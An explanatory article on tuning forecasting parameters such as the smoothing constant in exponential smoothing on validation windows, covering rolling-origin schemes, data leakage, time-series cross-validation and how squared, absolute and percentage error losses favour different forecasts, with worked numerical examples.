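# Tuning forecasting methods on held-out data and the choice of loss function

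## What it means to tune a forecasting method on held-out data

A time series is a sequence of values in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as monthly sales, hourly electricity demand or weekly hospital admissions. Forecasting methods use the values so far to estimate later ones, and most have parameters, which are numbers someone has to choose before the method can produce a forecast. Tuning on held-out data is one way to choose them. The forecaster sets aside a stretch of past data, forecasts it from the earlier data with each of several parameter values, and keeps the parameter value with the smallest error.

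Every forecast has an origin and a horizon. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point from which the forecasting begins. The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead that the forecaster needs to predict. A shop that has sales figures up to week 8 and wants forecasts for weeks 9 to 12 has its origin at week 8 and a horizon of 4.

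*Review of Automated Time Series Forecasting Pipelines* (Meisenbacher, Turowski and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes parameters that a method learns from the data in training from "hyperparameters", which the analyst has to set. The distinction depends more on practice than on mathematics. In simple exponential smoothing, for example, some forecasters let software estimate a number that others set by trial.

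### Simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing (SES) is about the simplest method with a parameter worth tuning. It suits series without a trend or a seasonal pattern. The forecast for the next period is a blend of the latest value and the previous forecast:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual value in period t, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast for it, and α (alpha) is the parameter. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, rearranges this into $\hat y_{t+1} = \hat y_t + \alpha(y_t - \hat y_t)$. The new forecast is the old one plus a fraction α of the last error. If the forecast was 100 and the actual value 110, an α of 0.2 moves the next forecast to 102, and an α of 0.8 moves it to 108.

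Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly shows that the forecast gives a weight of α to the latest value, α(1−α) to the one before, and α(1−α)² to the one before that. With α = 0.2, the weights begin 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, so the forecast averages over a long stretch of history. With α = 0.8, they begin 0.8, 0.16, 0.032, and the forecast stays close to the last value. At α = 1, it equals the last value, which forecasters call the naive forecast. The method also needs a starting level, a number used as the forecast for the first period. Since there are no new values after the origin, SES gives the same number for every period of the horizon, making the forecast a flat line.

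Some forecasters set α from experience. *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, a Portland State University page, gives a usual range of about 0.1 to 0.3. The textbook chapter *Simple exponential smoothing* describes estimating α and the starting level from the data as more reliable, and the standard way is to minimise the sum of the squared one-step errors. The two approaches can give very different values. In the course slides *Forecasting in R*, the least-squares fit to oil production figures from 1996 onwards gives an α of 0.83. A third approach is to tune α on held-out data, which requires dividing the history more carefully.

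### The split and the procedure

The forecaster divides the history into three consecutive periods. The forecaster fits the method on the first, the training data, and uses the second, the validation window, only to compare candidate values of the parameter. The forecaster uses the third, the test period, only to measure the accuracy of the finished forecasts.

Textbooks often describe only two portions. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a chapter from the same book as the one on SES, describes separating the data into training and test data as common practice. Two portions are enough when nobody uses the test data to make a choice. Once somebody has used the test data to pick α, the errors on it no longer give a fair estimate of accuracy, because the chosen α had the smallest error of several and part of its lead may be luck in those particular weeks.

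The procedure itself is short. Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2015), in *The Optimised Theta Method*, set it out for the Theta method, which combines a straight trend line with an SES forecast, but the steps are the same for any method:

1. Split the history before the final forecast origin into training data and a validation window.
2. For each candidate value, fit the method on the training data and forecast the validation window.
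3. Total or average the errors for each candidate value.
4. Keep the value with the smallest total.
5. Refit the method, with that value, on the training data and the validation window together.
6. Forecast the periods that are actually of interest.

In the paper's illustration, the history has 64 observations. The first 44 are training data, the next 20 are the validation window, and the goal is to forecast the 8 values after that. Step 5 is easy to skip, but without it the final forecast would ignore the latest 20 observations, which are nearly a third of the history and the part closest to the future. Refitting assumes that the value that did best when forecasting from observation 44 will still do well from observation 64. A single validation window is weak evidence for that, so many forecasters repeat steps 2 and 3 from several successive origins (rolling-origin evaluation).

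An error measured on a validation set may be called either "in-sample" or "out-of-sample", which can mislead readers of this literature. Fioruci and colleagues use "in-sample" for the training data and validation window together, whereas Hewamalage and colleagues report that forecasters often call evaluation on a validation set "out-of-sample".

### The error measures

Step 3 leaves open what counts as an error. For an actual value y and a forecast ŷ, the common choices for a single period are:

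- Absolute error: $AE = |y - \hat y|$
- Squared error: $SE = (y - \hat y)^2$
- Absolute percentage error: $APE = 100\,|y - \hat y| \,/\, |y|$
- Symmetric absolute percentage error: $sAPE = 2\,|y - \hat y| \,/\, (|y| + |\hat y|)$

Averages over several periods take an M for "mean": MAE, MSE, MAPE, sMAPE. Multiplying sAPE by 100 puts it in per cent, and it then lies between 0 and 200. The mean absolute scaled error divides the MAE by the average error of the naive forecast on the T training observations:

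$$MASE = \frac{MAE}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Percentage errors and scaled errors are often confused. Both remove the units, so an error in litres can be compared with an error in dollars, but they use different divisors. A percentage error divides each miss by the size of the series in that period (for sAPE, by the average size of the actual value and the forecast). MASE, a scaled error, divides every miss in a series by the same number, which is how much the series usually moves from one period to the next. A miss of 5 on a value of 1,000 is a percentage error of 0.5%. If the series normally moves by 2 a period, the same miss is a scaled error of 2.5, which is poor.

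The names are also confusing, because the "s" in sMAPE stands for "symmetric" while the "s" in sMAE stands for "scaled". Hewamalage and colleagues still group sMAE, whose divisor is the average level of the training data, with the percentage measures.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because percentage errors fail on ordinary data. If the actual value is zero, the APE is infinite, or undefined when the forecast is also zero. They tried a range of measures on three real series: one from the M3-Competition (a forecasting contest with more than 3,000 series), monthly stock returns for Disney, and monthly sales of a lubricant. MASE was the only measure they could use on all three. Its divisor is zero only if every training value is the same.

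A MASE below 1 means that the forecasts had a smaller average absolute error than one-step-ahead naive forecasts had on the training data. Values well above 1 are common at long horizons and do not necessarily mean that a method is bad, because forecasting one step ahead is easier. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest computing the divisor from naive forecasts over the same horizon, but warn that this is harder to implement and interpret.

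### A small example

Suppose the shop sold 100 units in each of weeks 1 to 6, then 110 in week 7 and 117 in week 8. These eight weeks are the training data. The validation window is weeks 9 to 12, with sales of 104, 105, 106 and 125. The candidate values for α are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the starting level is 100 to keep the arithmetic short.

Before week 7, every forecast is 100 and every error is zero. The forecast for week 7 is 100, which is 10 too low. With α = 0.2, the forecast for week 8 is 102, which is 15 too low. The level after week 8 is therefore 102 + 0.2 × 15 = 105, and this is the forecast for each of weeks 9 to 12. The same calculation applies to the other two candidates.

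| α | Squared one-step errors, weeks 1–8 (total) | Forecast for weeks 9–12 | AE, weeks 9–12 (total) | SE, weeks 9–12 (total) | sMAPE, weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 325 | 105 | 22 | 402 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 244 | 111 | 32 | 306 | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 181 | 115.2 | 40.4 | 410.2 | 9.0% |

On the validation window, α = 0.2 has the lowest absolute error and α = 0.5 has the lowest squared error, while α = 0.8 fits the training data best. Absolute and squared error favor different values because of week 12. With α = 0.2, the forecast is 105, which is within one unit in the other three weeks but misses week 12 by 20, and that miss accounts for 400 of the 402 in total squared error. MASE ranks the candidates in the same order as MAE because, within one series, it divides every candidate's MAE by the same number. Here that number is 17/7, about 2.4, so α = 0.2 has a MASE of about 2.3 despite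 its three near-perfect weeks.

The choice of α changes the final forecast. With SES run through week 12, the forecast for each of weeks 13 to 16 is 109.1 if α = 0.2 and 115.6 if α = 0.5. The numbers in this example are contrived to make the choices differ, and on much real data the choices would agree or nearly agree.

### Fitting, tuning and evaluation

Error functions can serve three separate purposes in a forecasting project. The software minimises the fitting loss when it fits the method to the training data. The forecaster minimises the tuning loss over the validation window to choose among candidate values. The evaluation measure is used to assess the final forecasts in the test period.

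The fitting loss, the tuning loss and the evaluation measure need not be the same function. Suppose the shop's software, instead of taking 100 as given, finds the best starting level for each α by minimising squared one-step errors over weeks 1 to 8. The forecaster then chooses α by the total absolute error in weeks 9 to 12. In week 17 the manager calculates the sMAPE for weeks 13 to 16 to compare this product with larger ones. The fitting loss is squared error, the tuning loss is absolute error and the evaluation measure is a percentage. Such mixtures are common. The M3-Competition used sMAPE as one of its measures, so anyone who entered it with SES, fitted in the standard way, minimised squared errors but was evaluated partly by a percentage measure.

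So "we used MAE" doesn't fully describe how someone tuned a method. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that judge every method by MAE but train the new method on absolute errors and its competitors on squared errors. Some of the new method's apparent advantage may then come from its fitting loss.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Holding data back leaves less for fitting the method until the refit. To avoid this, one could skip the validation window and choose α by the training errors. SAS's forecasting tool, for example, by default selects among models using one-step forecasts on in-sample data, according to SAS's *Assessing the Accuracy of the Models*.

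One objection is that fitting has already made those errors small. Fitting adjusts the method to the training data, including their random variation, and a method with more parameters can adjust more closely. A polynomial with as many coefficients as observations passes through every point, but its forecasts soon become absurd. The risk of overfitting is small for SES, which has only α and a starting level, and larger for methods that also fit a trend and seasonal factors.

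The other objection, which applies even to SES, is that people often need forecasts many steps ahead, while training errors, or residuals, are usually one-step errors, as *Forecasting in R* points out. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, holds that the ideal is to evaluate a method in the situation for which it will be used. For a forecast of the next twelve months, that means measuring errors over twelve months. Fioruci and colleagues similarly regard fitting with a focus on one-step errors as sub-optimal when the purpose is to forecast several steps ahead.

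What makes a forecast good depends on the horizon. The latest movements of a series may matter most one step ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a forecast 400 steps ahead, for which those movements may be irrelevant and trend and seasonality may decide the result. In SES, the choice of α is a trade-off between short and long horizons. A high α lets the forecast catch up quickly, which helped in week 8, when the shop's sales were still climbing. The forecast missed by 9 with α = 0.8 and by 15 with α = 0.2. But the forecast is a flat line, so anything temporary in week 8's sales stays in it for the whole horizon, and with α = 0.8 the forecast was about ten units too high for three weeks in a row.

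If the method correctly describes how the series arises, one-step fitting uses the data efficiently and gives parameters that also work for longer horizons. Problems arise when the method is only an approximation, as it nearly always is in practice. But minimising errors many steps ahead instead tends to pull α towards zero, and can pull it too far when the series is short and the horizon is long.

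## Setting up the validation windows

The forecaster has to decide where in the past the trial forecasts should start, how far ahead they should run and how many there should be. These choices determine which errors enter the total, so two reasonable set-ups can lead to different parameter values for the same series.

### Fixed origins, rolling origins and blocks

Fixed-origin evaluation uses a single origin, such as week 8 in the shop example, and needs one fit per candidate value.

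A fixed-origin result depends on what the series was doing at the origin. Week 8 was the top of a short climb, which hurt forecasts with a high α because they follow the latest sales closely. If the origin moves to week 9, the absolute errors for weeks 10 to 12 total 21.6 for α = 0.2, 21.5 for α = 0.5 and 20.2 for α = 0.8. The ranking reverses, though the differences are small. Fioruci and colleagues warn that local characteristics of the series easily influence a fixed-origin result, and Pellegrino (2020), in *Selecting Time-Series Hyperparameters with the Artificial Jackknife*, objects that a single split is not necessarily robust.

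In rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster repeatedly moves the origin forward, usually by one period, refits the method with the extra observation and forecasts again. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this procedure is also called "time series cross-validation" and "prequential evaluation".

A variant that needs less computation moves the origin forward by the full length of each forecast, so the forecasts do not overlap. In an example from Fioruci and colleagues, the history has 64 observations and the origins are at 25, 38 and 51, with 13 forecasts from each. Each candidate value needs three fits to cover all 39 held-out observations once, whereas moving the origin one period at a time over the same stretch would take 39 fits.

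### The general formula

Fioruci and colleagues wrote down one loss function that contains all three schemes:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{p}\;\sum_{j=1}^{\min(H,\,n-n_i)} g\big(y_{n_i+j},\ \hat y_{n_i+j|n_i}\big), \qquad n_{i+1} = n_i + m$$

Here θ is the candidate value, n is the length of the history before the test period, and $n_i$ is the i-th origin. The forecast $\hat y_{n_i+j|n_i}$ is for period $n_i+j$ and uses only data up to $n_i$. The function g is the tuning loss for one period, such as AE, SE or sAPE. The inner sum adds the errors from one origin and stops early if the data run out. The outer sum adds these totals across all origins.

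Four numbers define a set-up: the first origin $n_1$, the step m between origins, the maximum number of periods H forecast from each origin, and the number of origins p. The largest useful p is one plus the largest whole number strictly below $(n-n_1)/m$, because one more would put an origin at the very end of the data, with nothing left to forecast. The special cases are:

- Fixed origin: $m = H \ge n - n_1$, which leaves room for only one origin.
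- Rolling origin: $m = 1$ and $H \ge n - n_1$.
- Non-overlapping blocks: $m = H$.
- One-step errors over nearly the whole history: $n_1 = 2$ and $m = H = 1$.

Fiorucci, Louzada and Faluhelyi (2025), in *Forecasting Time Series by Theta Models*, provide the formula as an R function with these four numbers as arguments. By default, the first origin is ten periods before the end of the series, the step is five and H is ten. Someone who needs forecasts 18 months ahead but keeps the defaults will tune on 15 errors, none from a forecast more than ten months ahead.

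In the rolling-origin case above, every forecast runs to the end of the data, so later origins have shorter forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues instead define rolling-origin evaluation with a constant horizon, which can lead to quite different tuning.

### Counting the errors by horizon

Take a monthly series with a real horizon of h = 18, and use 18 origins one month apart, with H = 18.

Suppose the first origin is n − 18. From there the forecaster can check all 18 forecasts. From the next origin only 17 held-out months remain, and from the last, n − 1, only one. The total is 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171 errors, of which 18 are for one step ahead and a single one is for 18 steps ahead. Since there are 19 − k errors at horizon k, the mean horizon is

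$$\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{18} k\,(19-k) = \frac{1140}{171} \approx 6.7$$

Now suppose the first origin is n − 36. The last of the 18 origins is then n − 19, which still has 18 months after it. So every horizon occurs 18 times, and there are 324 errors with a mean horizon of 9.5.

The first forecaster is tuning mainly for the next six months, because 93 of the 171 errors (54%) are for horizons of one to six months and only 21 (12%) are for 13 to 18 months. For the second forecaster, each of those ranges accounts for a third of the errors. If the latest movements in the series improve short-range forecasts but worsen longer-range ones, the first forecaster will tend to choose a higher α for SES than the second.

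Counts understate the influence of the long horizons, because errors usually grow with the horizon. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable change, the expected squared error of a naive forecast is proportional to the number of steps ahead. Weighting each horizon by its share of the expected squared error raises the mean horizon to 9.5 in the first set-up and 12.3 in the second, so a gap between them remains.

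The two choices of first origin also draw on different parts of the history. When the first origin is n − 18, all 18 origins forecast the final observation, but only one forecasts the first held-out month. When it is n − 36, all 18 forecast month n − 18, a year and a half before the end, and none forecasts the final observation.

Scoring the last observation from every origin is a problem if that observation is unusual. In the shop's data, four origins at weeks 8 to 11 give total absolute errors of 84.8, 91.4 and 100.3 for α = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These totals are weaker evidence for 0.2 than four origins would suggest, because four of the ten errors for each α are for week 12, with its jump to 125. Those four errors account for 80.3 of the 84.8 for α = 0.2.

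Fioruci and colleagues compared eight set-ups, labelled (a) to (h), all with H equal to the real horizon. For h = 18 they work out as follows:

| Set-up | First origin | Step m | Origins p | Errors | Mean horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) fixed origin | n − 18 | 18 | 1 | 18 | 9.5 |
| (b) | n − 18 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 8.0 |
| (c) | n − 18 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 7.5 |
| (d) rolling origin | n − 18 | 1 | 18 | 171 | 6.7 |
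| (e) non-overlapping blocks | n − 36 | 18 | 2 | 36 | 9.5 |
| (f) | n − 36 | 9 | 4 | 63 | 8.9 |
| (g) | n − 36 | 6 | 6 | 90 | 8.7 |
| (h) rolling origin | n − 36 | 1 | 18 | 324 | 9.5 |

Set-up (e) covers every horizon evenly, as (h) does, but needs two fits per candidate value where (h) needs 18. On the M3 series, (d) gave the best forecasts overall and (h) the worst, by small margins, so covering every horizon evenly is evidently not all that matters.

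### Choosing the settings

A longer validation window leaves less data for the first fit. With 60 months of history, starting at n − 36 leaves 24 months, so each month's seasonal factor is estimated from only two observations. The parameter value that works best when the method is fitted on 24 observations may also differ from the one that works best on all 60, which the forecaster will eventually use.

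The difficulty is greatest in short series. Placing the first origin 2h observations before the end would have left fewer than four observations to fit in 192 of the 645 yearly M3 series and 52 of the 756 quarterly ones, so Fioruci and colleagues placed it at the fourth observation for those series. Four observations are very few for estimating even α and a starting level. With series this short, keeping a standard parameter value is probably safer, as is choosing one value for a group of similar series by minimizing the sum of their scaled errors.

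Adding older forecast origins gives more evidence, but that evidence may reflect conditions that no longer hold. In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) simulated series whose dynamics changed slowly over time. When the changes were very strong, validating only on the last block of data gave the least variable error estimates. When they were milder, schemes that validated on several later stretches did better.

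The step between origins matters too if the series is seasonal. With monthly data and m = 12, every origin falls in the same calendar month. That suits a budget forecast made each November, but a forecaster who issues a new forecast every month should test origins throughout the year.

The validation horizon should match the one needed in practice. The fixed-origin illustration in the Theta paper has a window of 20 observations, although the goal is to forecast 8. The mean horizon in that window is 10.5, against 4.5 in actual use, so a parameter value may do well there because it is accurate at horizons that nobody needs. The validation setup should also account for reporting delays. If the March figures arrive in mid-April and the first forecast needed is for May, one-step errors are irrelevant and the inner sum should start at j = 2. If truncated origins are unavoidable, the forecaster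 can average the errors separately at each horizon and then average those averages. This restores equal weights across horizons, but the average for the longest horizon may rest on a single error.

The formula does not specify how much of the past each fit uses. An expanding window uses all the data available at each origin. A sliding window drops the oldest observations as it adds new ones, which helps when old data are misleading and keeps every fit the same size. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, treat the length of this window as a parameter to choose by cross-validation. The final fit should follow the same rule as the validation fits. For SES, the choice of window often makes little difference because old values have small weights. Everything older than the latest 20 observations has a combined weight of about 1% when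 α = 0.2, but 36% when α = 0.05.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a trial forecast uses information from after its origin. It usually happens by accident, when people prepare the data before splitting the series.

Seasonal adjustment is a common case of leakage. Suppose December sales were 1.2 times the underlying level in four years and 1.5 times in the fifth, which lies in the validation window. The training data give a seasonal factor of 1.2, but averaging over the whole series gives 1.26. If the method correctly forecasts an underlying level of 100, the December forecast is 120 without the leak and 126 with it. Actual sales were 150, so the leak reduces the error from 30 to 24 without any improvement in the forecasting method.

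In the published algorithm for the optimised Theta method, Fioruci and colleagues test the series for seasonality and adjust it before choosing θ by validation, so the seasonal factors reflect the validation months. This leak cannot inflate the accuracy they report, because they keep the test period out of both steps. It could make the choice of θ worse, but probably only slightly, since every candidate value is applied to the same adjusted series. The harm would be greater if they used validation to choose whether to adjust the series, because the leak would help only the adjusted option.

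Rescaling can leak in the same way. If the analyst divides a growing series by its overall maximum before splitting it, and every training value falls below 0.5, the training data reveal that the series will double. Leaks also come from transformations whose parameter is taken from the full series, gaps filled by interpolating between earlier and later values, and outlier rules that use later data. External variables can leak too. A trial forecast of electricity demand should use the temperature forecast available at the origin, not the temperature that later occurred.

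Hewamalage and colleagues note that rolling-origin set-ups are especially prone to leakage, because each held-out observation joins the training data at a later step. The remedy is to cut the series at each origin before redoing every step that estimates anything from the data. A simple check is to replace all values after an origin with arbitrary numbers and rerun the code, which should leave the forecasts from that origin unchanged.

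### When ordinary cross-validation is defensible

In most of machine learning, people tune models by K-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data into K groups, fit on all but one, measure the error on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. Every observation is used for both fitting and validation, which helps when data are scarce. With a time series, however, the model trains on data from after the periods it predicts.

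Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that cross-validation with shuffling can be acceptable for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from a fixed number of preceding ones. The analyst arranges the series as a table in which each row holds one value and its predecessors, then shuffles the rows. The model's errors must be uncorrelated, which means that the preceding values in each row must capture all the dependence over time.

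Analysts can partly check this condition. Caceres and Hyndman, in *CVar {forecast}*, describe an R function that runs K-fold cross-validation on autoregressive models and applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation in the residuals, using 24 lags by default. If the test finds correlation, the argument for shuffling no longer holds.

Even uncorrelated errors do not remove the problem completely. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, splits each value $y_i$ into a predictable part $\mu_i$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$. If $\tilde\mu_i$ is the prediction from a model fitted without row i, the squared cross-validation error is

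$$(y_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2 = \varepsilon_i^2 + 2(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)\,\varepsilon_i + (\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, and the last measures how close the model comes to the truth. The middle term should average zero, and it does when the data are independent. In a time series, though, $\varepsilon_i$ is part of $y_i$, and $y_i$ helps predict the next value, whose row is in the training data. So $\tilde\mu_i$ depends on $\varepsilon_i$, and the middle term can have a nonzero average. This doesn't happen for the last observation, because there are no later rows, and forward-looking validation reproduces that situation at every origin. The bias can differ between candidates and so change which one is selected. It fades as the series gets longer, and Lusompa does not estimate how large it is in practice.

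SES works through the series in order, so shuffling the observations would destroy the sequence it depends on. For models that can handle missing data, Pellegrino proposes a method that avoids this problem by marking some observations as missing, leaving the rest in place, and averaging the forecast errors over many such versions of the series.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared eleven schemes by how closely each one's estimate of a model's error matched the model's actual error on the last 30% of the series. The first tests used three kinds of synthetic series, with 1,000 series of each kind and 200 values per series. All were stationary, meaning that their statistical properties did not change over time. On these series, cross-validation generally estimated the error more accurately than a single fixed origin.

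The result was different on 62 real series, where the best average rank went to a scheme that picks ten origins at random, trains on the stretch before each and tests on the stretch after it. A single fixed origin also did well. Shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the 31 stationary series and near the bottom on the 31 non-stationary ones. I would not rely on that first place, because it comes from few series. The same paper reports earlier work on Twitter data in which shuffled cross-validation did significantly worse than a version that keeps each group as one continuous block.

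In an earlier paper from the same group, *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues measured the bias on 53 real series. With regression trees and root mean squared error, the median difference between estimated and actual error was −0.126 for shuffled cross-validation, −0.015 for the blocked version and +0.006 for a single fixed origin. A negative figure means the estimate was too optimistic. Schemes that respect time order ranked better on the real series, but the differences in rank were not statistically significant.

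Schnaubelt found a similar pattern in more controlled simulations. Cross-validation had the smallest errors when the simulated process stayed constant, but its errors grew fastest as the process began to drift. On daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015, the gap between cross-validation and forward-looking schemes was about 10% of the estimated error.

Most of this evidence is about one-step forecasts of long series. The 62 series were half-hourly, hourly or daily, and many had thousands of values, so the rankings may not hold for 18-month forecasts from five years of monthly data. The experiments also did not test tuning directly. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) note in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* that earlier comparisons measured how well a scheme estimates a model's error, not how well it picks the best of several models. A scheme that underestimates every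 candidate's error by the same amount still picks the right one. Schnaubelt therefore prioritizes low bias when reporting accuracy and low variance when choosing between models.

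## Choosing the loss: what each one rewards

The tuning loss determines how much each error in the validation window counts, so the choice of loss can change which parameter value is selected. In the shop example, absolute and squared error favored different values of α.

Some of this disagreement is due to chance, but some is systematic. Suppose a forecaster knew the exact probability of every possible sales figure for next month. They would still have to give a single number, and the number with the smallest expected error depends on whether the error is squared, absolute or percentage.

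### The best single forecast under each loss

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, brings together the main results. Write Y for the uncertain future value and ŷ for the forecast. The best forecasts are:

- Squared error: the mean of Y.
- Absolute error: the median of Y, which has half the probability on either side.
- Absolute percentage error: the median of a reweighted distribution. To find it, multiply the density at each outcome y by 1/y, rescale so that the total is one again, and take the median.

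For squared error, let μ be the mean of Y. The error Y − ŷ is the sum of Y − μ, which averages zero, and μ − ŷ, which is a fixed number. Squaring and averaging gives

$$E(Y-\hat y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mu - \hat y)^2$$

The forecast has no effect on the variance, and the second term is zero only when ŷ = μ.

For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast by a tiny amount δ. The error grows by δ for every outcome at or below the forecast and shrinks by δ for every outcome above it. The expected error therefore changes by

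$$\delta\,\big[P(Y \le \hat y) - P(Y > \hat y)\big]$$

This is negative while more than half the probability lies above the forecast, so raising ŷ lowers the expected loss until ŷ reaches the median.

The same argument works for APE, except that each outcome's change of δ is divided by y. Low outcomes count for more, so the balance point is lower. For a die, the weights 1/y for rolls of one to six are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.17, which total 2.45. A roll of one has less than half the total weight, but one and two together have more than half, so the reweighted median is 2. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter by Stephan Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen, gives the expected APE of several forecasts for a die: 52% for a forecast of 2, 61% for 3, 71% for 3.5 and 81% for 4. The mean roll is 3.5, so someone judged by APE does best by forecasting far too low on average.

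A best forecast under APE does not always exist. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the problem to have finite values, and shows that at least one best forecast exists when they hold. The conditions can fail when outcomes very close to zero are common. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price of this kind and scored 100,000 daily forecasts from three imaginary forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process and forecast its true mean each day, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest MSE, as the theory predicts. But the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97) and a MAPE about 18 times lower, because the expected APE in this process falls as the forecast gets smaller.

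The pessimist narrowly won on MAE because the statistician was forecasting the mean, while absolute error rewards forecasting the median. In this simulation the median was less than half the mean, and forecasting the true median each day brought the MAE down to 0.86. The pessimist's win therefore does not mean that absolute error is a bad loss.

### A lognormal example

Sales and many other positive quantities are skewed, with most values moderate and a few very large. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution, is a common model for them. If the median is 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 0.5, about two thirds of the outcomes lie between 61 and 165.

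The mean is $100\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or about 113, because the large values pull it up. Multiplying a lognormal density by 1/y gives another lognormal density with its median lower by a factor of $e^{-\sigma^2}$, so the best forecast under APE is $100\,e^{-0.25}$, or about 78. The expected errors of the three forecasts are:

| Forecast | Root of expected SE | Expected AE | Expected APE |
|---|---|---|---|
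| 113.3 (mean) | 60.4 | 44.7 | 50.5% |
| 100 (median) | 61.8 | 43.4 | 43.4% |
| 77.9 (reweighted median) | 70.0 | 47.5 | 38.3% |

Cutting the forecast from 113 to 78 reduces the expected APE by about a quarter, but it raises the expected absolute error by 6% and leaves the forecast 35 units below average sales.

The gaps shrink quickly as the series becomes less volatile. With σ = 0.1, the three best forecasts are 100.5, 100 and 99, which are too close for the choice to matter. For a more volatile lognormal series plotted in Rostami-Tabar's *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (2026), they are about 4.5, 2.5 and 1.

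Other skewed distributions give the same order. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a gamma distribution, another common model for positive values, with a mean of 2. The best forecasts are 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under APE. The paper is mainly about forecasts that people add together, such as store forecasts that make up a regional total. Of these three kinds of forecast, generally only the means add up. For two independent series with this gamma distribution, the best APE forecasts sum to 1.386, but the best APE forecast of their total is 2.674. This is a good reason to prefer squared error when forecasts have to add up.

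In tuning, though, the forecaster can choose only among the forecasts that the candidate values produce. The weights on past values in SES sum to one, so if sales fluctuated around a constant level with the lognormal distribution above, SES forecasts would average about 113 whatever the value of α. Tuning α by APE could not bring that average down to 78. The choice of loss can shift the forecasts more when the parameter itself raises or lowers them, for example by controlling how steeply a trend continues.

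### What is known for sAPE

There is no equally simple rule for the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE). Its divisor includes the forecast, and Gneiting notes that losses weighted by the forecast need case-by-case treatment. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) says nobody knows which statistic minimises MAPE or sMAPE, but for MAPE it is Gneiting's reweighted median.

The argument used for absolute error still gives a condition that the best forecast must satisfy. For positive values, raising ŷ by a tiny δ changes the sAPE for outcome y by

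$$\frac{4y}{(y+\hat y)^2}\,\delta$$

upwards if y is below the forecast and downwards if it is above. So the best forecast is the median of a distribution reweighted by $y/(y+\hat y)^2$. This is circular, because the weights depend on the forecast, and there may be more than one solution to check.

Another way to write the loss is more helpful. For positive values,

$$sAPE = 2\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\,\big|\ln(\hat y / y)\big|\Big)$$

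sAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual. Because tanh is almost linear near zero before levelling off at one, sAPE nearly equals the absolute logarithm of that ratio when errors are small. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022), a paper on predicting the running time of computer programs, notes the same first-order agreement. The median minimises the expected absolute log ratio, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the outcomes. So when relative errors are modest, the best forecast under sAPE should be close to the median.

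In the lognormal example, the best forecast under sAPE is the median, 100, because the distribution is symmetric and single-peaked on the log scale and the loss is the same whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given ratio. For the gamma distribution with a mean of 2, solving the condition numerically gives about 1.74, a little above the median of 1.678. For the die, the best forecast is 4, with an expected sAPE of 46%, compared with 60% for a forecast of 2. The two percentage losses can therefore favor forecasts on opposite sides of the mean. For the die, APE favors a forecast well below the mean roll of 3.5, and sAPE favors one slightly above it.

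*The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) shows that when the actual values are counts, the forecast that minimizes sMAPE is always a whole number, and is zero if enough of the counts are zero. Kolassa concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should not use it. That seems right for series with many zeros. For a positive series well away from zero, "unnecessary" is the better description, because the forecast that minimizes sMAPE is then close to the median, which forecasters can get directly by minimizing absolute error.

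### A tuning example

The choice of loss can also change the result when there are just a few errors and no assumed distribution. Suppose the actual values in a validation window are 10, 100, 100 and 100, and three candidate values produce the forecasts below.

| Candidate | Forecasts | Total AE | Total SE | Total sAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 100, 100, 70 | **38** | 964 | 0.92 |
| B | 21, 111, 111, 111 | 44 | **484** | 1.02 |
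| C | 10, 100, 100, 140 | 40 | 1,600 | **0.33** |

A has the lowest total absolute error. B has the lowest squared error because it misses by 11 every time, and four misses of 11 add up to less squared error than one miss of 30. C has the lowest sAPE. Its only miss, 40, is the largest in the table, but the actual value in that period was 100, so the sAPE is just 0.33. A's miss of 8 in the first period has an sAPE of 0.57 because the actual value was only 10. C also has the lowest total APE, at 0.40, compared with 1.10 for A and 1.43 for B.

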